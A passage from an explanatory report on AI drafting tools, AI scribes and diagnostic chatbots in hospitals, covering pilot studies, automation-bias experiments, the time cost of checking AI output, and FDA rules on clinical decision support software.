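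Copying is a sensible response to the way the software works. A hospital doctor has to write a new note about each patient every day, and most of what was true yesterday is still true. If the doctor writes only what has changed, the next reader has to piece together the full story from many short notes. Telephone call notes, for example, repeat little, but each adds only 42 new words on average, so a reader would need to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. Steinkamp and colleagues therefore warn against simply banning copying.

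Copied text takes up readers' time. Half of Penn's patients had records longer than 4,285 words. At 250 words a minute, a doctor would need nearly three hours to read ten records of that length, which nobody has on an ordinary day, and about half of that time would go on text that appears elsewhere in the record. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest that overworked clinicians may give up on reading such records and miss findings that need follow-up. Copying also spreads mistakes. If a doctor enters the wrong drug allergy on Monday, there may be five copies of it by Friday, and a colleague who corrects one leaves the other four in place.

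Physicians read notes in a fairly predictable way. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, tracked the eyes of ten hospital physicians as they each read three notes, then asked them to give a verbal handover of the patient, as at the end of a shift. The physicians spent the most time on the "Impression and Plan" section, which explains what is wrong and what should happen next, and they read it slowly. They read the lists of medicines, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when these were longer. Only 9 percent of what they said in the handover came from outside the "Impression and Plan".

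Skipping the lists can be efficient, because software often fills them in and a doctor can look up the current values elsewhere. But a doctor who reads this cursorily is unlikely to notice a wrong dose in the list of medicines or an abnormal result that the plan doesn't mention. The experiment gives only a rough picture, since it had ten physicians and 30 readings. Brown and colleagues also did not vary how much of the text was copied or how much time the readers had, so the idea that copied text causes the skimming is a plausible inference. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* reports that staff in an eye clinic also did very little reading of old notes, which suggests that time pressure may contribute.

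The software that drafts replies to patients uses the last note as part of its input, so if a busy doctor copied an outdated plan into that note, the plan can appear in a fluent message to the patient.

### Drafted replies in everyday use

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an early five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023. When a patient wrote, Epic's software sent the message to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, together with facts such as the patient's allergies and the last clinic note. The clinician then saw a draft and could start from it or from a blank reply. The software did not attempt messages in languages other than English or messages with attachments, and about a quarter of all replies had no draft.

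The 162 clinicians used an average of 20 percent of the drafts available to them when they replied. Clinical pharmacists used 44 percent, while physicians and other prescribers in primary care used 15 percent. The average time to read and answer a message was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a change that was not statistically significant.

Drafts could have saved time without noticeably changing the average over all replies, because clinicians started from a draft in only about 11 percent of them (8.6 of 79.3 per person). If each of those drafts had saved a minute, the average time per reply would have fallen by only six or seven seconds. Clinicians' times varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from about 6 seconds saved to 29 seconds lost per reply. The pilot therefore had little chance of detecting a gain that small, and it does not show that there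 was one.

Among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average task load nevertheless fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. The tool seems unlikely to have lightened their work by that much, since clinicians used it for only one reply in nine. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it is no faster. But Garcia and colleagues had no comparison group, fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, and hopes for the tool could have influenced the answers.

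*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at nine Colorado clinics used even fewer drafts, 2,596 of 21,323, or 12 percent. One patient had written about a thin yellowish liquid running from one nostril. The draft mentioned a possible leak of the fluid around the brain and advised an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues thought this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant to the clinic the patient had contacted. The software had no information about the clinic's specialty. Only five of the 43 physicians and other prescribers who answered a survey said that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

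Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, collected 23 studies, most of which tested drafts outside everyday care. Like Garcia and colleagues, they overstate the pandemic rise in messages as 157 percent, but this doesn't affect the findings on drafts. In a study in everyday care by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In another, by Afshar and colleagues, physicians used 17.5 percent of the drafts at first, and use was 35.8 percent in a later phase that also included nurses.

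The overall evidence had changed little by 2026. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Some studies found that drafts saved time and others did not, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In one of the more favourable results, NYU clinicians who used drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7 percent, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. That is enough time to read about 80 words, and the article adds that reviewing and editing could cancel out the gain.

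Most of the published pilots used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Newer models may write better drafts, but similar complaints have continued. Researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 real primary care conversations to compare AI-written replies with what physicians would write. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. This method may count some harmless differences from the physician's reply as faults. But a missing follow-up question can matter a great deal. If a patient reports a headache and the draft only gives sound advice about painkillers, nothing on the screen reminds the clinician to ask about a stiff neck.

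### Why few used drafts does not mean few errors

Experiments look more worrying than the pilots. In a simulation that Hu and colleagues summarise, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of reply to 100 invented patient messages: those by cancer specialists, those by GPT-4, and those the specialists wrote with GPT-4's help. About 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. The physicians felt that the drafts made them more efficient, and their replies became more alike when they used them. The drafts may have improved the replies by reminding everyone of the same important points, or they may have anchored everyone to the same answer.

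The simulation and the pilots measured different things, so their results do not conflict. In the simulation, experts judged the content of every draft. The software in a pilot records when a clinician starts from a draft, but not whether the draft contained an error or whether the clinician noticed it. Clinicians at Stanford could also ignore any draft that looked unhelpful, and mostly did, whereas physicians in an experiment on AI-assisted replies have reason to work with the draft. In a clinic, a physician may also recognise at once that a draft is wrong because they know the patient, but the patients in the simulation were invented.

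If the rate of 7 percent had applied in Colorado and staff had picked drafts at random, about 180 of the 2,596 drafts they used would have been dangerous as first written. The real number was probably far lower. Messages about cancer treatment are riskier than most, and clinicians presumably rejected the worst drafts and corrected many of the others. Still, low use is not a safeguard on its own. If clinicians used 60 percent of the drafts instead of 12, they would have five times as many to correct.

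The evidence on how carefully clinicians edit the drafts they use is mixed. Tai-Seale and colleagues give examples in which physicians kept the pleasantries from a draft but rewrote the substance, which suggests they were paying attention. In Afshar and colleagues' study, clinicians used 2.6 percent of the drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used in the first phase almost unchanged. Some of these may have been good replies to simple questions. Editing is also a poor measure of checking, since a clinician can polish the tone of a message without looking up the dose in it.

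Nurses tended to trust the drafts more than physicians and other prescribers did. Eight of the 12 nurses in Colorado saw minimal risk of giving patients incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 prescribers. English and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have received harder messages, which are also harder for the software. In that case, both groups could have been right about the drafts they saw, but a hospital that asked nurses to take over physicians' messages during a surge would be giving them worse drafts than they had learned to expect.

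None of these pilots took place in an overloaded hospital. Most clinicians ignored most drafts on ordinary days, but a clinician with 40 messages to answer at the end of a long shift might use drafts that seemed too much trouble to fix on a quieter day.

### Visit notes from a recording

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and writes the visit note from it. These tools have spread quickly. At one large health system, more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*. Clinicians lose little by ignoring a drafted reply, but a scribe's note replaces work that they would have to do anyway.

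Estimates of the time saved range from seconds to minutes, partly because some studies lack a comparison group. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians who saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* summarises a study of 3,442 physicians. Those who used a scribe reduced their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, but colleagues without one also went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period. The scribe may therefore have saved as little as 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, per visit.

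Another multisite study, which *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* summarises, found that clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. The same review describes a randomised trial in which clinicians given either of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, scored higher on a measure of well-being than those given neither. DAX also reduced task load, though the estimate was imprecise. Random assignment meant that enthusiasts, who might have felt better anyway, could not choose to have a scribe. But the clinicians presumably knew whether they had one, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

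The evidence from conditions closest to a surge comes from emergency departments, where doctors see many patients in a row and can't control how many arrive. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers more than 10,000 visits. After adjusting for differences between patients and visits, the researchers estimated that a scribe saved 72.6 seconds of documentation per visit during the shift, or about 24 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 patients. Physicians could leave the scribe off and may have done so in the most difficult cases, which would make the saving look larger than it was.

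AI scribes can invent something, such as a normal heart examination that never took place, or leave something out. The emergency department review mentions both as reasons to keep evaluating the quality of notes. A doctor who remembers the visit can spot an invented finding when reading the note, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing in the note points to it. If a patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the scribe left it out, the note may look complete, and the doctor will notice only by recalling the conversation, which gets harder with every patient seen since. A doctor who sees 20 patients and signs the notes at the end of the shift has to remember what the third one said seven hours earlier, and replaying the recording would take as long as the visit.

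Clinicians may also become complacent as they get used to a scribe, and stop reading its notes to the end after a hundred good ones. Figures on time saved can't show whether this happens. If editing takes less time in the sixth month than in the first, the notes may have improved, or the doctor may have become faster at correcting them or stopped reading them properly. Software logs can't show it either, because they record how long a note was open but not whether anyone read it.

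Researchers need to know what an AI scribe got wrong and how the doctor responded. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes a suitable design, which St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne used in June and July 2025. The researchers collected the transcript of each consultation, the scribe's uncorrected note and the final note in the patient's record. Comparing the transcript with the uncorrected note reveals the scribe's errors, and the final note shows which of them the doctor corrected. However, the study collected data for only 28 days, and habits may take longer to change.

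### What a proper check would cost

The emergency department figures allow a rough time budget for a shift. To check a note properly, a doctor reads it from beginning to end, then confirms the most important facts, such as doses and allergies, and thinks about whether anything is missing. The median physician's note at Penn had 294 words, which takes about 71 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Allowing 30 seconds for the rest of the check, which is probably too little for a complicated patient, brings the total to 101 seconds.

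net saving = time saved on documentation − additional time needed for a proper check

The time that proper checking would add depends on how much checking doctors already do. The estimate of 73 seconds saved per visit is based on all the time they spent on notes during the shift, including any spent reading and correcting the scribe's version. If they already checked every note properly, the estimate accounts for that work, but if they signed notes unread, checking them properly would reduce the saving.

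| What doctors already do | Additional time needed per note | Net saving per note | Net saving over 20 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole note and confirm the facts | 0 s | 73 s | 24 min |
| Read the whole note only | 30 s | 43 s | 14 min |
| Sign without reading | 101 s | −28 s | −9 min |

A scribe could save 24 minutes a shift or add nine, depending on the doctor's habits. Most doctors probably fall between the two. Doctors with a scribe spent an average of 173 seconds on documentation per visit. That is enough time for a full check if they had little else to type, but the average doesn't show how they spent it. The reading speed and the length of the note are also assumptions. A scribe that writes 500 words where a doctor would have written 300 adds almost 50 seconds of reading to every visit.

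An experiment in primary care gives some support to the less favourable rows. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that clinicians in simulated visits spent 36.3 percent of the time on documentation without an AI scribe and 11.2 percent with one. But total visit time was not significantly shorter, and clinicians with a scribe spent extra time reviewing and editing the note. The experiment was too small to exclude a useful saving, but it suggests that some of the time saved on writing is spent on checking.

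### Whether drafts free attention or move the work

Supporters of drafting tools can argue that time is the wrong measure of their benefit. A doctor who doesn't have to type can listen to the patient, and one who starts from a draft may have more energy for the next decision. The improved well-being in the randomised trial is stronger evidence for this than any of the surveys without a comparison group. It is also fairer to compare a scribe's notes with doctors' own, which contain mistakes and are rarely proofread. About half of the text at Penn was copied, and a scribe that works from the day's conversation might reduce copying. If its notes contained fewer errors than the ones they replaced, patients could be better off even if nobody checked the notes.

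The opposing view is that drafts replace writing with checking, which people do less well. A doctor writing a note has to decide what matters about the patient, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit. Reading a fluent draft doesn't require this. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that drafts could add to clinicians' editing work, and reading time also rose in Tai-Seale and colleagues' study. The lower task load in the surveys could partly reflect less checking, as it may have among the Australian students who missed dangerous drugs.

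Both views can be right about different drafts. A reply that confirms an appointment takes seconds to check and does little harm if it is wrong, so the clinician almost always gains something. A note on a confused patient with 12 medicines may take longer to check than to write. Clinicians can get most of the benefit by using drafts for simple tasks and ignoring them for difficult ones, and the low use of drafted replies suggests that many already do something like this. But they need a moment to judge which kind of draft they have, and they have less choice with a scribe's note, because the alternative is to write the whole note from memory.

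The benefit also depends on whether clinicians keep the time they save or spend it on more patients. In the multisite study, clinicians with a scribe saw about 0.49 more patients a week, so some of the saved time apparently went into additional visits. That increase is small in an ordinary week, but a hospital with a full waiting room would have a strong reason to use all 24 minutes the emergency doctor saved to see more patients, and each patient would add another note to check.

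## Wrong chatbot advice, and safeguards that cost time

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a dose or date in a drafted message, which a clinician can look up, because the doctor may have to work through the whole case again. Researchers have tried to help doctors notice bad advice by training them, citing sources, adding warning colours or having them answer before the tool does. Some of these safeguards take time that an overloaded hospital doesn't have, and a hurried check can make decisions worse.

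### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow a chatbot's mistakes. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 participants in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary references and a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

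The researchers randomly split the physicians into two equal groups. One group got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the other got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians who saw unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses also scored lower in the group given errors, averaging 76.1 percent compared with 90.5 percent. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about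 28 points.

Reading the chatbot's advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted it. The advice could not mislead participants who didn't read it, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger than the average.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the 14-point loss may combine two effects. Wrong advice can lead doctors away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone, and it also deprives them of the help good advice would have given. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources alone, so this help may be small. If that was also true in Pakistan, most of the loss came from wrong advice misleading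 doctors. The Pakistan trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice.

The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, which a doctor in a crowded emergency department rarely has. But half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than in any useful tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that people are more likely to follow a chatbot than older software because its language is fluent and assured. This is plausible, but none of the studies in that review tested it directly.

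### Citations that make a wrong answer look checked

When researchers plant errors, they also decide how convincing the errors are. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead studied mistakes that an AI made itself. They built an assistant called CORA that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. In their experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and could then change their own answer.

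The share of correct answers rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after physicians saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. All of them had answered once before seeing CORA's answer, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

Citations are meant to speed up checking by letting a doctor read a highlighted passage instead of researching the question. The table shows what physicians did when they disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA was right.

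| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| The physician was right, and kept that answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Citations helped physicians recognise good advice but also made bad advice persuasive. When a cited passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage discussed the right disease or drug without showing that the answer was correct.

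There were few wrong answers, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated its sources generously. The experiment also required them to judge every passage before continuing, whereas a rushed doctor could skip the passage and still be reassured by its presence.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

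Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning that takes only a moment to read. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and, as in the previous year's trial, planted serious errors in three. This time both groups got the flawed advice, but only one got the warning, a "nudge" that encourages people to behave differently without forcing them.

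The nudge began with a line at the top of the panel that told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a coloured light. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the colour depended on the average confidence rating that three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

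Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points physicians lost to planted errors in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and the true effect could be much smaller. The score covers all six cases, so it does not measure how many errors the nudge helped physicians catch.

The time the lights add is unknown because the registered outcomes cover reasoning scores and diagnoses but not how long each case took. Seeing a red light takes a second, but the light is useful only if the doctor then examines the case more closely, which could take several minutes. During a surge, a doctor might learn to ignore red lights, just as many clinicians ignore alerts. A green light might save time, but it could also encourage cursory reading.

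The light may work less well on an AI's real mistakes. People had put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models checking them had a good chance of detecting them. If all three models are wrong about a new disease in the same way, they could approve the same wrong recommendation with high confidence. This is more likely because one of the three was GPT-5.1 itself.

### Answering before the tool does

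A hospital can also hide a tool's answer until the clinician has given their own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and it should keep clinicians from anchoring on the tool. The disadvantage in a surge is that a doctor who must always answer first cannot use the tool to save thinking time.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues measured the time such safeguards take by asking American volunteers to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing a medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately, and others saw it only after choosing a medicine themselves.

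In the second of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one countdown for the whole session and another that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds per alien. The best medicine earned one point, and an inferior one earned half a point. Overreliance is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants ended up agreeing with.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
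|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no time pressure | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Advice first, no time pressure | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Own answer first, no time pressure | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No AI, time pressure | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first, time pressure | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, time pressure | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, seeing the advice first made little difference. Under time pressure, people who saw it first agreed with far more of its mistakes but were 14 seconds faster per alien. Their average score was slightly lower, but the difference was not significant.

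Those 14 seconds matter if patients are waiting. At these speeds, a person who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points. A person who answers first treats about 22 aliens and earns 17 points. The faster person makes more mistakes in total, but the slower one leaves seven aliens untreated. Part of the delay came from the experiment's timer, which gave people who answered first another 20 seconds to consider the advice.

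In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timers. Overreliance on advice shown first did not rise significantly with the timers. But participants who began without them changed how they worked after a timed block, and stayed fast after the timers were removed. If clinicians do the same, they could keep working hurriedly after a surge ends.

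The safeguard helped some participants more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied on the advice more and those who overrelied less. Under time pressure, the heavier overreliers scored 55 percent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice before answering and 70 percent when they answered first. The other group did about equally well either way, and was faster when the advice came first. This exploratory analysis suggests that a hospital could save time by reserving the delay for difficult cases and for staff who tend to overrely. Overreliance in the first half of a session predicted overreliance in the second, so software could in principle identify these people, but staff might object to being sorted this way.

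Findings may also differ on whether haste makes people accept or ignore a tool partly because some people see the advice before answering and others see it after. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had answered, and those with less time were less likely to adopt it. In both experiments, hurried people tended to stay with whatever came first. In the pathology experiment, reliance rose slightly under the countdown even though participants had already judged the images. However, they had done so two weeks earlier and may not have remembered their first estimates.

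### A summary or a recommendation in the trauma room

Mastrianni and colleagues recruited 35 surgeons, emergency and critical care physicians and other providers from six American health systems, and excluded one from the analysis because of technical problems. Participants heard a spoken report on each of 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide, which gave them about two minutes per child.

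For three of the cases, participants had no AI support. For three others, a display collected the important findings as the speaker mentioned them and highlighted abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves and made a quarter of them wrong.

Participants made better decisions with the summary and recommendation than without support (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.01). If unaided clinicians are right 56 percent of the time, that odds ratio means they would be right about 70 percent of the time with both. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding a recommendation is better than showing only a summary. Neither display made participants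 slower.

The recommendation may have helped less than the result implies. In those six cases, final answers that participants chose while the report was still running, before any recommendation appeared, were right 64 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent with the summary alone, although the display was identical up to that point. Some of this gap arises because the first figure excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer, and the rest may be chance.

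Most participants had made up their minds before they saw the recommendation. In about a third of the decisions, they had already moved on to the next child. When they stayed, correct recommendations led them to fix a wrong answer 15 times, but they kept the wrong answer 51 times. Wrong recommendations led them to abandon a correct answer only twice.

In this setting, thinking first took no extra time, because participants had to listen to the report anyway. A trauma team similarly learns about a patient bit by bit, and software can't give good advice until it has the same information. But software that reads X-rays may have its answer ready before the doctor opens the image, so hiding that answer creates a delay.

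When physicians use a chatbot for diagnosis, it may matter less whether they consult it before or after forming their own opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI on its own.

### When checking makes decisions worse

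That last result raises the possibility that a doctor's check sometimes adds nothing. Hospitals tend to assume that it can only help, since a second pair of eyes may notice what the first missed. But a doctor who checks a tool can also overrule it when it is right. The effect of checking on the share of correct decisions, compared with accepting everything, is:

net value = P(tool wrong) × P(error caught) − P(tool right) × P(right advice overruled)

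P stands for probability. As an invented example, suppose a tool is right 95 percent of the time and doctors wrongly overrule 3 percent of its correct advice. If they catch 70 percent of its errors, checking gains 0.65 percentage points:

0.05 × 0.70 − 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0065

If they are rushed and catch only 40 percent, checking loses 0.85 points:

0.05 × 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.03 = −0.0085

Among 1,000 patients, the doctors introduce about 28 errors whether or not they are rushed. They correct 35 when unhurried but only 20 when rushed, so patients would be slightly better off with no check than with a rushed one.

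The example assumes that haste makes doctors catch fewer errors but doesn't change how often they overrule good advice. But rushed doctors may also disagree with the tool less often. If the share of good advice they overruled fell from 3 to 1 percent, the rushed check would gain 1.05 points instead of losing 0.85.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, and assumes that a doctor who catches an error then makes the right decision. If missing a case of sepsis is three times as bad as ordering an unnecessary blood test, even the rushed check could be worthwhile. The formula leaves out the time checking takes. At one minute each, 1,000 checks take almost 17 hours and, in the more favourable case, improve the outcome for six or seven patients. During a surge, clinicians might do more good by spending those hours at the bedside.

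Chanda and colleagues' experiment allows the same calculation with real decisions. Their counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. Physicians' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. In most of those 67, they had kept their own wrong answer.

0.125 × 0.337 − 0.875 × 0.104 = −0.049

The physicians would therefore have scored 4.9 points higher if they had always accepted CORA's answer, though they still did much better with CORA than alone. In the trauma experiment, participants who received the tool's recommendations were also less accurate than the tool, at about 65 percent compared with 75 percent. That comparison is less informative, because the researchers chose both the borderline cases and the tool's accuracy.

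Exam questions and written cases give the chatbot an advantage because all the relevant information is on the page. On a real ward, a doctor can also see that a patient looks grey, or know that the recorded weight is wrong. With that knowledge, doctors could catch well over the third of errors that physicians caught in Chanda's study.

### Why better models make checking harder to justify

As tools improve, doctors have fewer errors to catch and more correct advice that they could wrongly overrule. The next table varies the tool's accuracy and keeps wrongful overruling at 3 percent, as in the invented example.

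| Tool is right | Share of errors doctors must catch to break even | Net value if they catch 70% | Net value if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | +11.6 points | +5.6 points |
| 90% | 27% | +4.3 points | +1.3 points |
| 95% | 57% | +0.65 points | −0.85 points |
| 98% | Impossible | −1.5 points | −2.1 points |

If a tool were right 98 percent of the time, doctors who overruled 3 percent of its correct advice would add more errors than they removed, even if they caught every mistake it made. They would have to become more selective about when they disagree with it.

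Chatbots have outscored physicians on some written cases for years. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, which included emergency physicians, the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Physicians who could use the chatbot gained little, so they evidently did not adopt many of its correct answers. In Chanda and colleagues' tests, CORA answered 93 percent of a larger set of questions correctly when it ran on GPT-5, a model from 2025. If physicians treated that version as they treated the weaker one, the loss from checking would be 7.3 points instead of 4.9. They might well trust a better tool more, which would reduce the loss but also make the tool's remaining errors harder to catch.

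Instead of abandoning checks altogether, a hospital could check only the results most likely to be wrong. Suppose the earlier tool, which is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, has a warning light that marks 100 results, including 25 of the 50 errors. Rushed doctors who check only those 100 results catch ten errors and wrongly overrule about two correct results, for a net benefit to about eight patients. Checking all 1,000 results would take ten times as long and leave a net eight or nine patients worse off. But checking only the marked results misses the other 25 errors, and the approach depends on the light being a good guide to where the errors are.

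### One fault in many patients

The strongest reason to keep checking an accurate tool is that its errors may be concentrated in one group of patients. Doctors make different mistakes, so one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. A hospital that uses the same software everywhere can repeat one mistake on every patient with a certain feature, as the old sepsis score apparently did with feverish COVID-19 patients.

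An average accuracy of 95 percent says little about a week in which that happens. Suppose the tool suddenly falls to 60 percent because a new disease confuses it. Even rushed doctors, who catch 40 percent of errors and wrongly overrule 3 percent of correct advice, then gain 14.2 points by checking:

0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.142

With equal numbers of patients, the benefit of checking in one such week outweighs the losses from about 16 ordinary weeks. Checking therefore works somewhat like insurance, with a small loss in most weeks and a large benefit in a few. A surge makes checking more valuable, because a new disease can increase the tool's errors and the number of patients at the same time.

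Repeated errors also give a hospital more chances to notice them. If ten patients receive the same wrong advice and each doctor independently has a 40 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one doctor does is over 99 percent. But the doctors may all miss it for the same reason, such as a citation that appears to support the advice. Even if one of them catches it, somebody still has to connect the cases, because a doctor who overrules the advice may not know that colleagues on other wards have accepted it.

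## Rules for software used when there is no time to check it

In the United States, whether the government regulates a tool depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including software intended to help diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some decision support software from this oversight, on the condition that clinicians can review the reasons for a recommendation instead of simply relying on it. A company can sell exempt software without first showing FDA that it works.

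### Four conditions for the exemption

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. This guidance is not binding, but it tells companies which products FDA expects to regulate. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
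2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

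Software that reads chest images always fails the first condition, however much time the doctor has. So does software that analyses frequent measurements, such as hourly pulse readings, because FDA counts these as a pattern, whereas it counts a single blood pressure reading as medical information. Software that gives a specific instruction fails the third condition, because FDA considers that it directs the professional's judgement instead of supporting it. Software that gives a list of options can pass, even if it ranks them.

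For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that makers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. They should also explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and the software should point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. FDA wants the most important information to come first so that it doesn't overwhelm the reader, but a clinician who has no time to open the explanation still can't use it.

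### Urgent decisions in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

FDA introduced urgency and automation bias when it interpreted the four conditions, which mention neither. Its September 2022 guidance dealt with them mainly under the third condition. Software failed that condition if it was for time-critical decisions or if it gave only one recommendation, which users might accept without considering alternatives. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA was adding requirements not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

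FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Commissioner Martin Makary wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that FDA unusually made the changes without asking for public comment. FDA reissued the document on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions. In March, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth.

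FDA still does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" meets the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for the software's advice. The agency also still warns in its guidance that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

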